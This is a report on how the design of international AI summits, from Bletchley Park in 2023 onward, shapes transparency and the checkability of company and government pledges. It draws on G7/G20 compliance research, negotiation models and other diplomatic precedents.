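# How the design of international AI summits affects transparency and commitments

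## What a summit's format is and what makes a pledge checkable

Governments have hosted a series of international AI summits since November 2023. Four have taken place, and Switzerland will host a fifth. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with researchers, civil society groups and executives of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The summits are not based on a treaty and cannot make law. Governments endorse joint political declarations that are not legally binding, and companies make voluntary pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of earlier promises to the US government, describes the summits as a "key generative process" for pledges of this kind.

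| Date | Host | Attendance | Main outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | about 150 | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | lower than at Bletchley Park | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | more than 1,000 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
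| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | about 600,000, including exhibition visitors | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | planned | – |

The attendance figures for Bletchley Park and New Delhi do not measure the same thing. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives approximately 150 representatives. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a cap of 100 for the same event and more than 1,000 participants for Paris. For Seoul, CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports only that attendance was down. The New Delhi figure of 600,000 comes from a government page, Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and most of those counted must be visitors to a public exhibition rather than participants in the talks. The responsible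 minister put exhibition visitors at more than 500,000 at the closing press conference, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026).

### The choices a host makes

A summit's format consists of the host's choices about who attends, which sessions are open, what goes on record, how the outcome text is produced and what else happens on site. No standing body makes these choices for the host.

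The invitation list usually comes first. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley Park meeting, said its list was short because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Hosts also decide how much of the list to publish. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes organisations such as Anthropic, Tencent and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but not the names of the people they sent. Hosts can instead admit the public, or use a list for some rooms and open others to everyone.

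A summit's programme can include closed and open sessions, panels, working groups and an exhibition. Only invitees hear a closed session, while the press or public can follow an open one in the room or online. In a panel, a few speakers address an audience for about an hour, and this rarely produces a text. Working groups meet for weeks or months before the summit and give their proposals to the host. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, whose author sat on the summit's steering committee, reports that the Paris organisers ran regular working group consultations and open calls for ideas on five themes. At an exhibition, companies and countries show what they have built. The one in New Delhi covered more than 70,000 square metres, according to India's Press Information Bureau.

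A record of proceedings, such as a recording, a transcript or a chair's summary, lets people who were not in the room learn what happened there. There are summaries from Bletchley Park. In one, the UK government wrote that "multiple participants" thought voluntary commitments would in due course need a legal or regulatory footing, and that others had debated the risks of open-source models. It did not name the participants. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) does much the same for the first day's roundtables. Outsiders can learn the topics and the range of opinion from records like these, but cannot hold any government to what its minister said.

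The outcome text for the Paris summit was drafted before the meeting. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, officials at the Council of the European Union sent delegations the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), marked for restricted circulation. The text described the summit's discussions in the past tense, although they had not yet taken place, and gave the number of participating countries as "XX". The version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada says "over 100". Anyone who wanted to change the wording had to do most of the work before the summit opened, and the audience at the sessions, however large, did not see the drafting.

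Follow-up is any later check, by the host or anyone else, on whether signatories kept their word. A secretariat, a standing office that prepares meetings and keeps records, could do this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists tracking commitments among a secretariat's possible tasks, but notes that the office would cost money, require negotiations to create and reduce hosts' freedom. Eighteen months later, the series still relied on an ad hoc arrangement, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026).

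### An open meeting and an open signatory

"Transparency" can mean two separate things here. One is the openness of the meeting, which is how far outsiders can see who took part, what they said and how the text came about. The other is disclosure by signatories, which is what governments and companies publish afterwards about how they carried out their promises. A host controls most of the meeting's openness, but disclosure depends on what the signatories do after the summit ends.

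The Bletchley Park summit shows that companies can disclose their policies even when the meeting itself is closed. The public could not attend, and the record names no speakers. Yet on 27 October 2023, days before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their AI safety policies after the British government had encouraged them to. According to the ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the purpose was "to enable public scrutiny". Outsiders could read and compare the seven companies' policies. The example is imperfect because the policies describe what the companies intended and came out before the summit had agreed anything.

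In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report that the general public could take part in the New Delhi summit, although the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke. Despite this openness, they found no framework for tracking deliverables from one summit to the next, so there would be no official place to check a year later what any signatory had done. The summit did produce a company pledge to release aggregated data on how people use AI, which Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe in *For People, Planet, and Progress*.

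Neither kind of transparency amounts to accountability, which requires whoever made a pledge to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Published documents can give such a judge evidence, but publishing them does not ensure that anyone has that role.

### Five questions for a pledge

A checkable commitment answers five questions: who will do what, by when, shown by what public evidence, and checked by whom.

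A checkable pledge has to name the company or government responsible, because if the duty falls on "participants" or "the industry", outsiders have nobody to ask. It has to promise an act that a stranger could recognise once it had happened. "Publish" describes such an act, but "strengthen" usually does not, because nobody has stated how strong the thing was to begin with. The pledge also needs a date, since without one a signatory that has done nothing can truthfully say it has not finished. There has to be evidence, such as a document, dataset or test result, that the public can see and that would be missing if the signatory had broken its word. Someone other than the signatory then has to compare that evidence with the promise.

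This last part overlaps with what arms-control specialists call verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Answering the five questions requires less, since a checker may only have to read a website and needs no right to inspect a data centre.

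Here are two invented pledges. The vague one reads: "We will work together to promote the safe and responsible development of advanced AI." The precise one reads: "By 31 March 2028, Larkfield AI will publish on its website the results of its cyberattack tests for every model it released to customers in 2027. The auditor Moss & Hale will state publicly by 30 June 2028 whether any model is missing."

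| Question | Vague pledge | Precise pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who? | "We", so nobody in particular | Larkfield AI |
| Will do what? | "Work together to promote": one joint press release would count | Publish cyberattack test results for every model released to customers in 2027 |
| By when? | No date | 31 March 2028 |
| Shown by what public evidence? | None | The results on the company's website |
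| Checked by whom? | Nobody | Moss & Hale, in a public statement by 30 June 2028 |

The vague pledge meets none of these criteria, so no signatory can ever break it, and nobody will be able to say in 2028 whether the signatories kept it. It can still have some value, because rival governments that sign it have at least accepted a common vocabulary that a later text can build on.

The precise pledge still has gaps. Larkfield could run weak tests and publish them in full, and Moss & Hale would check only whether the list is complete, not whether the tests are good. Larkfield could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use, which the words "released to customers" don't cover. The five questions establish whether outsiders can settle a factual dispute about a promise, but not whether the promise was worth making, since a company could make a fully checkable promise to do something trivial.

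Real pledges often answer only some of these questions, and some gaps are more serious than others. Outsiders can volunteer to check a pledge. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts AI companies among its members, announced in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it would track progress on commitments from all four summits. But a volunteer cannot set a deadline the signatory never accepted, or read evidence the signatory never published. The call for "measurable indicators" in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) therefore seems right. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found guiding principles in the New Delhi Declaration but no accountability mechanisms, which leaves outsiders very little to track.

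### How a format could change the results

A negotiator can offer a concession in private and then withdraw it, but doing the same in front of an audience may look like weakness. Public negotiation does, however, let the audience see who blocked a stronger text. Researchers were studying this trade-off in other fields long before the AI summits. The number of participants also matters. CSIS judged that the French decision to bring in participants from more than 100 countries made consensus much harder. Velasco and colleagues argue that, in general, small groups reach concrete results more easily but lose legitimacy with those left out.

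The agenda may matter more than a summit's format or how checkable its pledges are. A summit is unlikely to produce a pledge on a subject it never discusses, however well the organisers run the sessions. So far the host has set the agenda, and Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. They argue that a host that takes little advice may get decisive outcomes but risks serving only its own interests. Open agenda-setting brings in more views but makes it harder to keep the summit focused.

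An audience can also put reputations at stake. According to CSIS, a select group of companies at Seoul's online leaders' session had to present the safety measures they had taken. That requirement gives executives a reason to have measures to report. Velasco and colleagues go further, calling the summits a "forcing function" on companies and crediting them with giving safety teams more influence inside firms. They are well placed to know but not disinterested. One main co-author, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, and two others work at Google DeepMind.

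The next summit can serve as a deadline for a pledge. In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, signatories that had not yet published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, were to do so before the Paris summit. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* adds that each framework was to set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Such a deadline is easy to set and remember, and missing it makes the next summit awkward for a company, though how awkward depends on the host. CSIS found that many signatories had complied by the time of the Paris summit, but none presented its framework there, and they used the stage to show new products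 instead.

Hickok and colleagues complain that the summits are often closer to trade shows than to forums for discussing governance. A large summit draws more press, which should make a broken promise more embarrassing, but it also gives reporters hundreds of other things to cover. That competition for attention weakens the pressure to keep promises.

### Four cases and too many moving parts

The raw pattern across the four summits appears to support the claim that bigger, more open summits produce weaker promises on safety. Attendance at Paris and New Delhi was far higher than at Bletchley and Seoul, and Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's.

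But much else changed too. Between the Seoul and Paris summits, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as US president and AI models became far more capable. The Paris summit also had a new host, which called it the AI Action Summit and, according to CSIS, shifted the emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI. Any of these changes could explain a different kind of outcome, and four summits are too few to separate their effects. Velasco and colleagues, who view the flexible format favorably, concede that its successes could also be due to the determination of particular heads of state, and that the early hosts had expertise in AI safety that later ones might lack.

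The summit's size alone cannot explain why the United States declined to sign the Paris statement, because it signed in New Delhi, at a much larger event and under the same president. CSIS notes that the reported American objections in Paris concerned the statement's content, including its references to inclusivity and the environment.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is between the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. They took place about six months apart, during the same US presidency, with the same invitation list and with Britain as host or co-host. Companies signed a common pledge with a deadline only in Seoul. The format may explain this difference, but Seoul's organisers could also build on the declaration, contacts and published company policies from Bletchley Park.

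Dates and documents within a single case are probably better evidence than comparisons across all four cases. If several companies publish their frameworks in the last weeks before a summit's deadline, the deadline very likely contributed, regardless of who was president at the time. A few might still have published without it. When the UK government announced the Seoul deadline, it made an exception for developers that had "already done so".

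## What earlier summits and negotiations showed about openness and compliance

Four AI summits are too few to show how a summit's format affects its results, but other international meetings have a much longer record. A research group at the University of Toronto has checked the promises of G7 leaders since 1996, and economists and political scientists have studied open and closed negotiation for about as long. One large difference is that governments made most of the promises at the older forums, while companies make many of the important ones at AI summits.

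### Bargaining in front of an audience

In January 1918, US President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". A year later, Wilson and the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met privately in Paris and settled the main terms of the peace with Germany.

*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) gives a reason why even someone who sincerely values openness might negotiate in private. It models a representative bargaining for constituents who cannot tell whether the representative is loyal to them. If they watch the talks, any concession looks disloyal, so even a loyal representative takes a harder line than the situation calls for, and the talks may collapse. If the talks are private, the constituents see only the result, so the representative can make concessions when a deal is worth it. However, a disloyal representative can also give away what the constituents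 wanted and tell them that nothing better was on offer.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two countries share a fishery and each sends a delegate to negotiate catch limits. Both delegates must agree to any deal. A fair deal is worth 3 to each country's public and 3 to each delegate. The delegates could also add an exemption for the big fishing companies, which would leave each public worse off than no deal but earn each delegate 5, perhaps in future favours. If the public is watching, a delegate loses 4 in reputation for making the concessions a fair deal requires and 8 for granting the exemption.

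| Outcome | Each public | Each delegate, doors closed | Each delegate, doors open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair deal | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Deal with the exemption | −1 | 5 | −3 |

In open talks, both delegates refuse everything, because the best payoff they can get is 0. This protects the publics from the exemption, but they also lose the fair deal. In closed talks, delegates who would never take the companies' favours sign the fair deal, and the others sign the exemption. If *p* is the chance that closed talks end in the exemption, each public's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 3 − 4*p*, which is better than no deal as long as *p* is below three quarters. Different payoffs would change the threshold, but the trade-off would remain.

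Publishing the outcome has a different effect from opening the talks. Suppose the delegates bargain in private, but both governments must publish the full text, including annexes, before it takes effect. Voters can now find the exemption, so the delegates again lose 8 for it. Each delegate still gains 3 from the fair deal, provided that voters judge it by what it brings them and not by who gave way first.

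Doubts about a negotiator's skill, as well as loyalty, can produce posturing. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, by the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith, models negotiations in which the people being represented are unsure how skilled their negotiator is. Open doors lead the less skilled negotiators to bargain more aggressively to look better than they are. However, toughness can also get a negotiator a better deal. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who follow the talks can break them off after a rejected offer. This makes the other side less willing to reject offers, so the negotiator with the audience can ask for more. That model gives only one side an audience, whereas every government at a summit has one.

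Closed talks can also harm people who aren't represented in them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has governments consult privately before a dispute goes to a panel, because states seem to settle more readily that way. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, which examines trade flows product by product, argues that this privacy lets the two governments strike deals at the expense of other countries. This could happen even if both delegates served their own publics well.

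### Scoring the promises of the G7 and G20

The G7 is a group of large, rich democracies, and the G20 adds big emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Leaders of both groups issue communiqués that, like the AI declarations, have no legal force. The Toronto researchers identify the commitments in these texts, which they define as discrete, specific and publicly expressed promises of future action, and choose a small set to track until the next summit. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of the 148 commitments from the G7's 2025 meeting in Canada.

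Using public documents and press reports, analysts give each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. They convert an average score *S* to a percentage with the formula 50 × (*S* + 1), so a government that has only started work on a commitment still scores 50%.

This half credit explains why published figures for the same summits differ so much. *AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) counts only promises that members fully met, while the averages include the half credits.

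| | G7 | G20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises fully met | 62% | 54% |
| Average score over all years | 78% | 71% |
| Latest final report | 80% (2025 summit) | 70% (2024 summit) |

The long-run averages come from *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit in Évian, and *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026). The latest G20 score comes from *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025), which tracked 13 of 174 commitments. Its selection rules favour commitments where analysts can measure compliance and members can make some progress within a year. A score of 70% therefore describes a sample of fairly workable commitments, and compliance with the other 161 is unknown.

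The meaning of a score depends heavily on how the promise is worded. One of the G7's assessed commitments in 2025, to "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East", scored 81%. A promise to take "actions that support biological diversity" scored 100%, but it is hard to imagine a G7 government taking no such action. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals, with a set of criteria for minimum standards. Of the three, the roadmap comes closest to passing the five-question test for a checkable commitment, because an outsider can find out whether the document exists.

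### What goes with a kept promise

Rapson and Kirton ran regressions on 5,994 assessments from the G7 and 7,940 from the G20, each covering one member's compliance with one commitment. In the G20, compliance was 55% more likely when ministers met before the summit, 46% more likely when the member was the host, and 37% more likely when the commitment used strongly binding words such as "pledge". It was 40% less likely when the commitment included a specific date and 55% less likely when it included a sum of money. These percentages must refer to odds, since some G7 effects exceed 100% and a success rate of 62% cannot double. For a promise with an even chance of success, an earlier ministerial meeting would then mean a chance of about 61%, and a specific date about 38%.

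Kirton and Rapson's earlier analysis, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, had similar findings. Compliance scores were 4.4% higher where ministers had met on the subject, 12.3% higher where commitments used binding language and 15.1% lower where they set a specific date. The researchers think the first two are the most likely to be real causes, because ministers can exchange information and firm wording can create a sense of urgency, but they warn against treating any of the effects as definitely causal.

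Although the result for dates looks awkward for anyone who wants pledges with deadlines, removing the date would not make a government do more under any of three possible explanations. Kirton and Rapson's explanation is that a date makes compliance harder, though they add that leaders may still want dates. Scoring probably contributes too, because an analyst can mark an undated promise as work in progress year after year, but that mark is harder to justify once a deadline has passed with nothing delivered. Governments may also put dates mainly on their bigger undertakings.

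Other studies of the same forums report better results for commitments with dates. Kirton's 2026 review lists short deadlines among the factors associated with higher compliance on climate, and deadlines among those for reform of the international financial institutions. In the G7 regressions in Bracht and Nguyen's *Comparing G7/8, G20 and BRICS Compliance* (2018), a multi-year timetable had a small positive coefficient that was weakly significant in one model and insignificant in another. The coefficient for involving ministers was indistinguishable from zero, which weakens the case for involving them, the most popular recommendation in this literature.

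Narrow wording seems to improve compliance slightly. Kulik, in *G7 France*, reports that the G7's gender commitments with the lowest compliance were broad statements of support. Commitments that included some text on how to carry them out averaged 76% compliance, against 73% for those without, though this three-point gap could easily come from the choice of commitments.

All these correlations are weak. Together, the characteristics of the summits, economies and promises that Rapson and Kirton measured explained 7.3% of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3% in the G20. These figures are McFadden's pseudo-R², which tends to be lower than the ordinary R², but they are still small. A separate machine-learning model correctly predicted 88% of G7 outcomes and 86% of G20 outcomes in data not used to train it. The model may help officials guess which governments will fall short, but it does not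 show hosts which change to the summit format would improve compliance.

Domestic politics can outweigh all of these factors. In the report on the 2024 G20 summit, the United States, whose government changed hands two months after the leaders signed, had the lowest compliance score, at 27%. Brazil, the host, and the European Union tied for the highest, at 92%.

### Promises that ask for nothing new

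A high compliance score may also mean that governments promised very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this objection to scholars they call the managerial school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Those scholars had found that states generally keep their agreements with hardly any enforcement. They concluded that most breaches come from ambiguous texts, weak administrations or events beyond a government's control, and that help and consultation work better than punishment.

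Downs and colleagues compare the reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut back on orchestra rehearsals. She counts about as few wrong notes at its concerts as at those of a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, so we can learn little from the number of breaches unless we also know how difficult the promises were. Downs and colleagues propose measuring difficulty by depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

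A tariff example shows why deep agreements need enforcement. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100%, and both gain if both cut. Each would gain even more in the short run by cheating while the other cuts, and as the agreed cuts deepen, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will raise its own tariff again. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, and even a threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of no more than about 37%. States that cannot or will not punish each other are therefore limited to small cuts, which they do honour.

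History offers some support for this. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 allowed the superpowers' combined nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, roughly what both were planning. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty credited with causing them. Where cooperation deepened, as in European integration and world trade, member states also strengthened the courts and penalties.

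Burton (2016), in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, found something similar at summits. She rated 108 commitments from six years by whether they promised a step under the government's control, such as more aid, or an outcome beyond it, such as lower inflation. The correlation between ambition and compliance was strong, at −0.78. But Burton describes comparing both single commitments and yearly averages, and the correlation would be much weaker evidence if it came from only six yearly averages. Her scale also counts an outcome as more ambitious partly because the government cannot control it, so some of the failures may be bad luck.

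Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements had little enforcement behind them, such as the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system was a large part of the reason. One reply to their argument is that a shallow agreement can be a first step. From 1990 onwards, the parties to the Montreal Protocol turned a partial cut into a full phase-out, and Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the treaty's success to its clearly defined scope. Downs and colleagues could answer that the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which is a form of enforcement.

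The best replies are attempts to measure what a state would have done without the promise. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restrictions on certain payments were less likely to impose them afterwards. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that countries tended to accept the rule when they were already prepared to obey it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. So some promises change behaviour, though by less than the raw compliance rate suggests.

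Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes between compliance, which means that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule changed conduct. A government can comply with a rule that had no effect on it, or miss a demanding target after doing far more than it otherwise would have. For a voluntary pledge, the useful comparison is between what the signatory did and what it had already planned to do.

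### Pledges with a date to come back

US president Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits, which ran from 2010 to 2016, to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. They were meant to get specific actions from governments that did not want a new treaty. At the first summit, in Washington, leaders brought "house gifts", pledges of what their own country would do or had just done. From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", joint pledges that did not need the other countries' consent. The groups ranged from three to 35 members.

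The Arms Control Association (2012), a campaign and research group, checked public sources and found that governments had completed about 80% of their national pledges from 2010 by February 2012. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, counted more than 90% of 60 pledges as complete by the next summit, in Seoul that March. If both counts followed the same rules, governments finished several pledges in the last few weeks. Cann and colleagues say that each approaching summit put pressure on leaders, who did not want to look weak on security. But the gap may exist only because the researchers classified some pledges differently.

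The gift baskets have no comparable completion rate. In some, members committed to precise technical projects, while in others they expressed support for a theme or described work already under way elsewhere. More than half of the 14 offered in 2014 updated earlier ones, often with a report on what the members had done since.

The shallow-promise objection applies here too. The US-Korea Institute (2012) notes that the list of completed pledges included Britain's ratification of a UN convention on nuclear terrorism in September 2009, seven months before the summit. Other actions were harder to dismiss. Ukraine removed all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, and the number of countries holding weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 24 by the end of 2015. Cann and colleagues write that the summits accelerated plans that had existed for years, which is a real effect but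 a more modest one than creating the plans.

Reporting was voluntary, and at first governments resisted it. During preparations for the 2012 summit, they rejected a common template because they objected to reporting on non-binding promises. Even so, more than 90% of them published progress reports in 2012 and again in 2014. The reports varied too much for easy comparison, and outside groups did the checking. Completion rates measure progress on pledges that the governments wrote themselves. *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit*, by Davenport (2012), who worked at one of the outside groups, welcomed the completed pledges but stressed how much remained to be done.

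The Open Government Partnership, which eight governments founded in 2011, went further by giving the checking to a permanent body. Each member government writes an action plan with civil society groups, usually for two years. Reviewers from the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then rate how far the government has completed each commitment and, unlike the G7 scores, separately rate whether the commitment made government more open. A ministry that builds an unusable data portal may get full marks for completion and poor ones for results.

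The partnership can also impose a modest penalty. In 2016 it declared Azerbaijan inactive for restricting civil society groups, rather than for missing a deadline. Such a penalty is unlikely to influence a government that doesn't care about its reputation in a voluntary partnership. Still, the partnership combines reviewers, a timetable and a penalty, which the nuclear summits never did.

### How many at the table

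Nearly every state takes part in the UN climate talks, where decisions require consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated the core of a text among themselves. When it came before the full conference, a few governments objected to both its content and how it was negotiated, so the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it.

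David Victor had warned against this way of negotiating three years earlier, in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (2006). He argued that the few countries that produce most of the world's emissions should bargain among themselves first and let others join later. In a smaller group, fewer countries can veto a deal, and each can see more easily whether the others are doing their part. He also preferred non-binding agreements, because governments that fear legal consequences tend to promise only what they are sure to deliver.

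Small groups have two weaknesses. The states left outside may refuse to accept the result, as happened at Copenhagen, and the members can shift burdens onto people who are absent, as in the WTO disputes. A country with tiny emissions that is threatened by flooding, for example, has a great deal at stake but little to offer the large emitters in return.

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 shows that a nearly universal meeting can reach a deal. Negotiators reached it by letting each country decide its own contribution, much as the nuclear summits had done, and by adding a detailed system of monitoring and reporting. Because countries set their own targets, they no longer had to agree on who would cut how much, which had been the hardest question, but they could also choose easy targets.

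Internet governance went furthest in including people from outside government. A UN summit in Tunis in 2005 created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that anyone may attend and where companies, campaigners and engineers speak alongside ministers. Its mandate gives it no oversight function and makes its work non-binding. Participants can use the forum to get a subject onto other people's agendas, but it makes no decisions that they could change.

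They had more influence at NETmundial, a meeting that Brazil hosted in São Paulo in 2014 to draw up principles for the internet. The organisers published a draft for comment, and at the meeting governments, companies, civil society and academics queued at separate microphones. The final text included strong language on human rights. Many campaigners were disappointed that it listed net neutrality, the idea that network operators should treat all traffic alike, as a topic for later discussion.

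Outsiders had the most influence where the organisers needed their agreement. In 2014 the US government offered to give up its supervision of the internet's system of names and addresses if the people who ran and used it could agree on a replacement. Open working groups spent two years writing a plan. The government accepted it, and the change took effect in October 2016. Participants could win new powers over the organisation in charge, such as the ability to remove its board, because the government had made their agreement a condition.

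### Expectations for AI summits

This record suggests that the openness of an AI summit's panels has little effect on the strength of its declaration. Officials draft the text in advance, so they make few concessions at the panels that an audience could punish. Negotiating the text in public would probably make it vaguer. Drafting it in private and then publishing it in full, with the names of those who accepted it, would probably preserve most of the room for compromise. It would not protect countries or groups that had no part in the drafting.

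Larger summits are more likely to produce pledges that each signatory chooses for itself, or statements too general for anyone to oppose. A small group within a large summit could still agree on something precise, as with the gift baskets. Consultations will probably change the outcome only where the organisers have committed to using the answers or need the participants' consent, so the number of people consulted is a poor guide to their influence.

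If the next meeting has a fixed date, signatories should do more to meet their pledges shortly before it, especially if they have to report there in person. This effect should fade if the next host drops the subject. Pledges with dates may well have lower completion rates than vague ones, so a summit with a lower completion rate may have obtained more from its signatories. The host's own record on its pledges should look better than average.

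None of these effects is likely to be large. The G7 and G20 results leave most of the variation unexplained, and they concern governments, whereas companies have to consider competitors, customers and investors. The most informative evidence from the AI summits will come from comparing what a signatory planned before the meeting with what it did afterwards.

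## Bletchley Park, 2023: a small meeting by invitation

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that London host a global summit on AI by the end of 2019. None took place until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one the following month. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", but he also said his government would not "rush to regulate", and a summit let him act on the risks without passing a law.

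### A narrow subject and a short guest list

The hosts restricted the subject to frontier AI, by which they meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. They concentrated on two risks: misuse, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control over the models. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation were risks too, but argued that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with them. The hosts capped attendance at about 100 because of this focus and the small venue.

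Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said he would invite only companies building the most powerful models. According to UKTN, he denied that this was meant to protect them from competitors and said the point was to scrutinise them properly. The final list was broader and included Sony, the data-analysis company Palantir and the trade association techUK. UKTN counted 40 industry bodies on it, half of them with headquarters in the United States (*US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, 2023).

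Most of the UK government's programme consisted of roundtables. On the first day, after opening speeches, delegates split up to discuss four kinds of risk, and then what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should each do. A panel on AI in education followed. On the second day Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met ministers from other countries.

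### What people outside could see

Anyone could watch the keynote speeches online. The organisers kept reporters out of the roundtables, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review*, but the chairs described the discussions in a livestream at the end of the first day. The government's written summaries named the chairs but no other speakers.

Anonymity may have let people speak freely. The UK government's summary of the roundtable on losing control of AI includes a suggestion of a possible pause in some frontier development. Its overall summary of the summit records another bold idea, that governments might presume a model dangerous until someone has proved it safe. Neither idea appears in the declaration. Readers also cannot tell who suggested them, and it would have been major news if a company had asked for a pause on its own work.

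The official wording was also milder than what some participants said. The summary of the roundtable on companies' safety policies credited the companies with "significant progress", though it called for further work within months. Outsiders learned that some participants were less satisfied only because the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, chose to speak to Computer Weekly. She said that the companies' presentations were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework" and that many people in the room had found them inadequate.

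Even attendance was hard to establish. In January 2024 the UK government told Parliament that it would publish a more detailed list of attendees "in due course", and that it was still making sure this would comply with data protection law. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that, according to China's own ministry, its vice minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. Britain had not listed China among the participants, Wu was missing from the group photograph, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

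People without an invitation could attend other events. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes five days of talks and panels, mostly at the British Library, which independent organisers ran alongside the summit and put online afterwards. The government and its partners also held 24 consultation events. In its summary of these, the UK government reported support for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk, and the summit then commissioned one. The consultation may have prompted this, or officials may have highlighted a request that suited an existing plan. The summary isn't enough to tell which, because the government warned that any view in it might have come from just one participant.

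### The objection from unions and campaigners

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated it with Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and set out the signatories' case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that concentrated on speculative risks while a few large companies shaped the rules. They were more concerned about people who lose a job because of an algorithm or are unfairly profiled by a lender, and wanted those communities to have an "equal seat at the table".

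The UK government listed 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry, so the guest list only partly supports the charge that technology companies dominated the summit. Two of the 46, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, had backed the letter, but the list included no trade unions.

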